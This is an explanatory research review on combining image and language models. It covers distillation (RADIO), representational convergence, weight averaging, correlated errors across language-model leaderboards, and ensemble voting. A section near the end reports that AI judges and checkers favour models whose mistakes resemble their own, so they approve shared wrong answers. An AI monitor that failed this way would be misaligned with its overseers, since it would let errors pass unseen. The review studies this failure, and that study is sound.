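A version without labels chose the more confident teacher for each image and worked about as well. It chose the other network for 72% of the images that only that network got right, and for 9% of those that only the student got right. As in the ensembles, confidence was a good indicator of which network was right.

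Researchers building general-purpose vision networks have gone further by distilling several very different teachers into a new student. The best-known examples are Nvidia's RADIO models. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes how small additional networks translate the student's features into each teacher's, and how training reduces the mismatch with all the teachers at once.

Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, used three teachers: SigLIP2, which learned from images with text; DINOv3, which learned from images alone; and SAM3, which outlines objects in images. The table compares the larger of their two students with SigLIP2 and DINOv3. Higher scores are better.

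| Test | SigLIP2-g (1.2 billion parameters) | DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion) | C-RADIOv4-H (0.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 84.75 | – | 83.09 |
| ImageNet, by most similar images | 86.39 | 85.42 | 86.59 |
| ADE20k, labelling each pixel | 42.7 | 55.9 | 55.20 |
| Pascal VOC, labelling each pixel | 72.7 | 86.6 | 87.24 |
| NAVI, 3D understanding | 49.4 | 64.4 | 63.44 |
| SPair, matching parts of objects | 42.6 | 58.7 | 60.57 |

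The student beats both teachers on three tests and comes close to the better one on the rest, with about a tenth of DINOv3-7B's parameters. So a lack of capacity is probably not the reason ordinary training misses some of these features. But the student learned them from teachers that had already found them, and other improvements to its training may account for some of its lead.

The merged model also did not learn everything its teachers can do. When it replaces SAM3's image network, it scores 44.7 on a test of outlining objects, compared with SAM3's 54.1. Including SAM3 as a teacher also did not improve results on the other benchmarks that Ranzinger and colleagues selected. *RADSeg* (2025) notes that RADIO keeps a separate summary of the image for each teacher, so the merging is also incomplete inside the network.

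Outside evidence for merging is mixed. *CorrCLIPv2* (2026) compared various networks for finding similar image regions. RADIO, a merged model, gave the best results, but PE-Spatial, which merges SAM and CLIP, did worse than networks trained on images alone.

### Are all networks converging anyway?

Combining networks will help less in future if they are all coming to compute the same features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they are, and that capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality whatever their objectives and data. They reason that fewer solutions remain as a network has to handle more tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They also expect larger networks to have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

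Their main measure looks at which items a network treats as similar. For each item i, one finds its k nearest neighbours according to the features of network A and of network B, then calculates the share they have in common:

alignment = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Among 78 vision networks, those that did better on a range of other tasks were more aligned with one another. Huh and colleagues compared the neighbours of Wikipedia images with those of the images' captions, and found that better language models were also more aligned with vision networks.

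But the highest alignment between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01 for the roughly 1,000 pairs Huh and colleagues used, so the agreement is real. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference, and they accept that networks can't converge fully if they receive different information.

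Whether accurate networks have similar features also depends on the test images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found many pairs of networks that were accurate on ImageNet but had dissimilar features, and no such pairs on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers. It also tested whether the pairs with the most similar features on one dataset were the most similar on another. This held most often for networks trained on images alone, and least often for comparisons between image-text and supervised networks. CLIP is an image-text network and ResNet-50 a supervised one, so their similarity on one dataset may be a poor guide to their similarity in general.

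In 2026 the dispute turned to what exactly converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when their features are unrelated. Wider networks have more chance similarity, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling which image goes with which caption and measuring the similarity that remained.

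The correction weakened the trend in measures of overall geometry, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities in one network with those in the other. The correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

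You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, agree about distances but find that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They compared the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each network and found growing agreement there too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links the networks share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction for picking the best-matching layers could have removed the trend in CKA. They consider it an open question whether networks converge in their overall geometry.

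These results don't contradict the finding that differently trained networks make different mistakes, because similar geometry doesn't imply similar mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet's features with those of six networks, including CLIP-S, SimCLR and ViT-B/16, and found that CKA and error consistency were not well correlated. Six comparisons are few, but the result is plausible because CKA compares how two networks arrange all the images, whereas a prediction can depend on a small difference between two similar classes. For example, two networks can both place terriers close together and far from trucks, yet predict different breeds for the same picture.

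Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that networks can also give nearly the same outputs with quite different features. They construct two classifiers that favour the same class for every input but arrange the clusters of inputs differently. As both become more confident, the difference between their output probabilities shrinks towards zero, while their features stay just as different. They saw a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10. One therefore has to compare models' mistakes directly to find out whether they are converging. Among language models, such comparisons suggest that they are.

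## Tests on shifted data and on language models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured accuracy almost entirely on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which resemble the ones most of their models learned from. In use, a classifier often receives images that differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The paper does not test for this, but its appendix cites other work, including *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), as evidence that diverse ensembles handle unfamiliar data better.

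Roy and colleagues studied the narrower problem of whether a classifier of skin conditions can detect when a patient has a condition absent from its training data. They trained it to identify 26 common conditions and tested it on rare ones kept out of training. An ensemble of models with different objectives and ways of learning features detected these cases better than an ordinary ensemble. But a model can flag an unfamiliar case without being able to classify it, so this result provides little evidence about accuracy under distribution shift.

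### Why CLIP is accurate on unfamiliar images

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that researchers collected by nearly the same procedure as the original test set. CLIP loses about 6. Other common tests use sketches, artworks, objects at odd angles, and photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. More accurate models tend to do better on all of these, so researchers compare each model with what its ImageNet accuracy would predict:

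effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β is a curve fitted to models trained only on ImageNet. A positive value means a model does better on the shifted images than an ordinary ImageNet model of the same accuracy.

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in its data, its objective and its use of text. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested which of these differences explain its robustness. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, then trained the same kind of network on those images both contrastively with these captions and conventionally with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, training with captions did not improve robustness, and neither kind of model was nearly as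 robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

A second experiment kept varied images but removed most of the text. Fang and colleagues took a network trained with SimCLR, which ignores captions, on about 15 million Flickr photographs. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images.

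This suggests that training data is also a large part of why CLIP and ALIGN make different mistakes from ResNet-50. It agrees with the result for BiT, whose mistakes were just as unusual without a contrastive objective. But it isn't proof, because robustness depends on how many shifted images a model gets right, and two equally robust models can fail on different images. The models that Fang and colleagues trained on identical photographs, with and without captions, could test this. If their error inconsistency at matched accuracy were no higher than that of two restarts, the objective could hardly be the cause.

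### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Gontijo-Lopes also co-authored two papers on combining models to improve robustness. Both methods average the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from a problem with CLIP. Fine-tuning all of its weights on ImageNet made it more accurate there but less accurate on shifted data. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the original:

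new weight = (1 − α) × zero-shot weight + α × fine-tuned weight

The table gives their results for a large CLIP model, with α = 0.5 for both averages.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| CLIP with a trained linear classifier | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Average of these two | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| CLIP with all weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
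| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned CLIP | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and trained linear classifiers also tests ordinary ensembling, because the two share the same features and differ only in the final linear step, where averaging weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging outputs. This ensemble is 1.5 points worse than its better member on ImageNet, but at least 2.5 points better than either member on the shifted data. Confidence helps to explain this, as it did for ResNet-50 and CLIP-S. The trained classifier was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier was more confident on the shifted images, so the average tended to follow the one better suited to the data.

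An earlier study by Mustafa and colleagues, which Wortsman and colleagues cite, found smaller gains from combining models with different pre-training data. On shifted images, such an ensemble beat an ensemble of 15 models trained on the same dataset by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

One can average the predictions of any two models that choose among the same classes, but averaging weights is far more restrictive. ResNet-50 and ALIGN have different architectures, so their weights don't correspond. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starts have matching sets of weights, but weights in the same position can serve different purposes. If one network detects fur where the other detects wheels, their average may detect neither. Such averages typically do no better than an untrained network. Fine-tuned copies of one network mostly keep its original arrangement, and accuracy usually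 stays high along the straight line between their weights.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, used this fact to average many models. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with random hyper-parameters. They then added the models to the average one by one, from best to worst, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The "soup" of five models was 81.0% accurate on ImageNet and 50.8% on shifted data, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. An ensemble, which averages the models' predictions, had almost the same accuracy (81.2% and 50.8%) but has to run every model. A soup of much larger models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time.

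Wortsman and colleagues credit *No One Representation to Rule Them All* with inspiring their varied set of models, because it had found gains from ensembling runs with different hyper-parameters. Varying the hyper-parameters helped the ensembles in that paper only a little, but it did benefit soups. It made the models move in more varied directions from their shared starting point, and pairs that diverged more tended to gain more from averaging.

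Neither method can combine ResNet-50 with ALIGN, so these results don't show how robust an ensemble of such different models would be to distribution shift.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Public leaderboards record the answers of hundreds of language models to the same multiple-choice questions, which makes it possible to compare mistakes on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer:

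| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. There, agreement between two models was 6.6 points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they shared an architecture. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. For two models from different companies, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts about 60% agreement if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

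Some of this may come from errors in the answer keys, since two models that both answer a question correctly appear to share a mistake if its key is wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

Agreement on wrong answers also differs from error inconsistency, because Kim and colleagues measured it only on questions that both models get wrong. Two models could fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong answers, or rarely fail together but always choose the same wrong answer when they do. The results therefore don't imply that an ensemble of two language models would gain little.

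Goel and colleagues combined both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It uses the same formula as error consistency, (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), but measures agreement differently. Suppose each model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities. Observed agreement is the chance that the two picks match, averaged over all questions:

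c_obs = average over questions of Σ_i p1(i) · p2(i)

Here p1(i) and p2(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2) · m

where q1 and q2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The factor m is the chance that two random wrong answers coincide, which is one third for questions with four options.

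For example, suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete certainty. Both are right on 45% of the questions, exactly one is right on 30%, and both are wrong on 25%. Their error consistency is 0.38 regardless of which wrong answers they give. CAPA is 0.49 if their wrong answers always match and 0.06 if they never do.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, a trend that parallels the convergence of features in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. CAPA tends to rise with confidence. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the options scores 0 even against an exact copy of itself. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so confidence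 alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a similar result for forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, mostly about future events, had an average correlation of 0.77. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of the outcomes were "yes" and the forecasts were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the errors would still have a correlation of about 0.74.

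### Models that check or train other models

Kim et al. and Goel et al. studied how shared mistakes affect the use of AI models to evaluate other models. Gontijo-Lopes's paper is about image classifiers and doesn't discuss oversight.

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's written answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions,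 by 51% to 41%.

Kim and colleagues showed a simple way this can happen by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. A wrong answer then counts as right if the judge model gave the same one, and a right answer counts as wrong if the judge model got the question wrong. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

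The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. If both get a question wrong, the checker will approve the other model's answer whenever it matches its own. At the HELM average, this would happen 60% of the time instead of the 33% expected by chance. Using a checker from another company may not help much if both models are highly accurate. Goel and colleagues find this worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to spot.

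It is less clear how far this applies in practice. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, and most of these experiments measured how well models answer questions. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and limited to multiple-choice tasks.

Differences between models can also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one that has already learned the task. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The large models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 points below their supervisors. Training raised their accuracy by 7.4 points, which put them ahead of their supervisors. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to the supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the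 accuracy gap).

Some of this gain seems to come from knowledge that the large model lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but the large model got wrong even after training on the correct labels. When trained by the supervisor instead, the large model answered 42% of them correctly. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance variation between training runs, as in the image experiments of Roth and colleagues.

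### Majority votes and better-chosen ensembles

Newer language models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because models that get a question wrong usually choose the same wrong option.

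That conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. It fell short of the best model partly because of shared mistakes, but also because the weakest model, which was right on only 57.7% of the questions, had a vote that counted as much as Gemini's. The 98.4% is not good evidence that the models collectively know nearly all the answers, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of them.

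Majority voting also ignores confidence, which accounted for much of the improvement in the ensembles of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. Suppose two models each give option A a probability of 40% and option B 35%, while a third gives A 5% and B 90%. A majority vote chooses A, but averaging the probabilities chooses B, by 53% to 28%. Averaging helps only if correct models tend to be more confident than incorrect ones. Manrique and colleagues asked the models for an answer and a justification but not for probabilities, so their results can't show whether averaging would have done better.

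Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) show in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that a mixed ensemble can beat one made of the most accurate models. They prove that if models made independent errors, the best ensemble of a given size would contain the most accurate ones, but that this no longer holds when errors are correlated. In one of their examples, a true-or-false medical question, a group of models from four companies with an average accuracy of 72% votes for the right answer, while a group made up mostly of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, votes for the wrong one.

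Their method builds an ensemble one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. It consistently beat choosing the most accurate models, both on true-or-false questions about medicine and general knowledge and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. But unlike a simple majority vote, it needs questions with known answers to learn how the models' mistakes are related.

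Turkmen and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what extra models can add. They assume that all models have the same accuracy a, and that a shared element of difficulty correlates their errors to the same degree ρ. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining them, the error rate can't fall below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models with 80% accuracy, this limit is about 12% if ρ is 0.5 and about 5% if ρ is 0.25. Under these assumptions, once an ensemble is large, the only ways to reduce its errors much further are to use more accurate models or ones whose mistakes are less alike.
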